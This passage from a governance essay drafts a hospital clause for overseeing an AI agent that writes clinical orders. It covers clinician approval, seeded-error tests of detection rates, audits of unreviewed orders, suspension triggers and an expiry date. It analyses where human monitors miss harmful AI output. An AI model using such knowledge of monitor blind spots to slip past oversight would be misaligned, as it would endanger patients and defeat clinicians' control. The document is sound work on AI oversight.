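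The filter did better in the trial, where it sent clinicians 1,000 of 10,000 orders. Suppose these included 30 of the 100 harmful orders, and clinicians stopped 24 of those 30, or 80 per cent. The other 70 never reached them, so 76 harmful orders got through in total. If clinicians working without the agent wrote 90 harmful orders per 10,000, patients would still be better off with the agent and the filter. But a minimum detection rate for reviewed orders would ignore the 70 that no clinician saw, so the clause also needs a check on unreviewed orders.

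The draft clause might read:

1. The agent must not write letters that give a serious diagnosis, or any order that could kill a patient if it were wrong. A clinician writes these.
2. A clinician must approve an order in advance if staff would be unlikely to notice and undo a mistake in time, if it is a repeat scan, or if the filter marks it as risky.
3. The agent may carry out other orders at once. Clinicians can suspend, change or cancel them, and any patient can ask for a clinician to decide.
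4. Clinicians must stop at least 70 per cent of seeded errors and refuse no more than 8 per cent of sound orders.
5. Each quarter, an outside reviewer places 100 new seeded errors at random among about 10,000 approval requests.
6. Each quarter, reviewers also grade 900 of the roughly 90,000 orders that went ahead without approval.
7. No clinician receives more than 20 approval requests a shift, and each ward sets aside 20 minutes a shift for them. Further requests go to a colleague or wait.
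8. The committee reviews the clause after six months. The agent stops after 12 months unless the committee has renewed the clause.

The minimum is 70 per cent, although clinicians caught 80 per cent in the trial, because chance affects every round of testing. If their true rate is 80 per cent, they will catch fewer than 70 of 100 varied faults in less than one round in 100. If it has slipped to 60 per cent, they will fall below the minimum in about 97 rounds in 100.

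The triggers for changing the rule could be:

| What happens | What the committee does |
|---|---|
| Clinicians stop fewer than 70 of the 100 seeded errors | Stops the agent from proposing the kinds of order they missed most, until a better screen or a second reviewer passes a new test |
| Reviewers find 13 or more harmful orders among the 900 | Improves the filter, and suspends the kinds of order responsible |
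| An order seriously injures a patient | Suspends that kind of order the same day and investigates |
| The vendor makes a major update to the agent | Repeats both tests on a few wards before the others get it |
| Clinicians refuse more than 8 per cent of sound orders | Asks them why, and corrects the screen or the filter |
| Reviewers find no harmful order among 600 of one kind that needs approval, and mistakes of that kind do only mild harm | Lets that kind go ahead without approval |

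At the trial's rates, the reviewers would expect to find about seven harmful orders among the 900. They would find 13 or more by chance in only about 3 quarters in 100. If the rate of harmful orders doubled, the test would detect it only about two times in three, so the committee should also watch the trend over several quarters. The last trigger rests on the 3/*n* rule. With no harmful orders among 600, the committee can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 200 is harmful. That limit may be low enough for a duplicate blood test but not for an order that could cause lasting injury.

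Tightening the rule should usually mean giving the agent less to do. None of the responses to a bad result adds prompts, although that would be the natural reaction after an accident. If clinicians are missing faults because they have too much to read, more prompts would make the problem worse.

The hospital should also put the clause into its contract with the vendor, including access to the logs and the right to suspend the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly require organisations using the systems to carry them out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that until the postponed rules apply, only a contract is likely to settle whether the human safeguard is real. A standards body could adopt the structure of the clause and leave each hospital to justify its own figures.

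### When there is no time or data for a trial

Sometimes the committee has to decide before it can run a trial. It can still make a rough estimate of whether approval is worth requiring for the time being. Let *p* be the share of orders that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound orders that clinicians refuse. Let *H* be the damage that a harmful order does and *D* the damage from blocking a sound one. Leaving aside the clinicians' time, approval does more good than harm if:

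*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, and clinicians catch only 10 per cent of those while refusing 3 per cent of sound orders. For their review to prevent more harm than it causes, a harmful order would have to do about 300 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. A potentially fatal overdose might be that much worse than a day's delay, but a booking at the wrong clinic would not. So a cautious mandate can be reasonable even if overseers are poor at catching errors, provided the errors are grave.

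The requirement must also be one that people can carry out. They can realistically approve ten high-risk orders a shift, but probably not 200 orders of every kind. The delay must also be tolerable, so urgent care can't use approval queues unless someone is always available to answer.

Utah's first phase meets most of these conditions. Doctors have to approve renewals in advance for only 250 patients, and either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time. That is a sensible precaution while nobody knows how well the AI performs.

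A provisional mandate should come with a quick test. The hospital can plant 30 faults in a week, and if clinicians stop only five, their true detection rate is very unlikely to be above a third. If that is too low given the potential harm, the hospital can have clinicians write those orders themselves or delay using the agent for them.

The mandate also needs an expiry date, because a temporary rule can easily become permanent if nobody has to defend it. The committee should decide in advance that, if there is no new evidence by that date, the agent will stop writing orders that could cause grave harm, and the approval requirement will lapse for bookings and other orders that are easy to correct.
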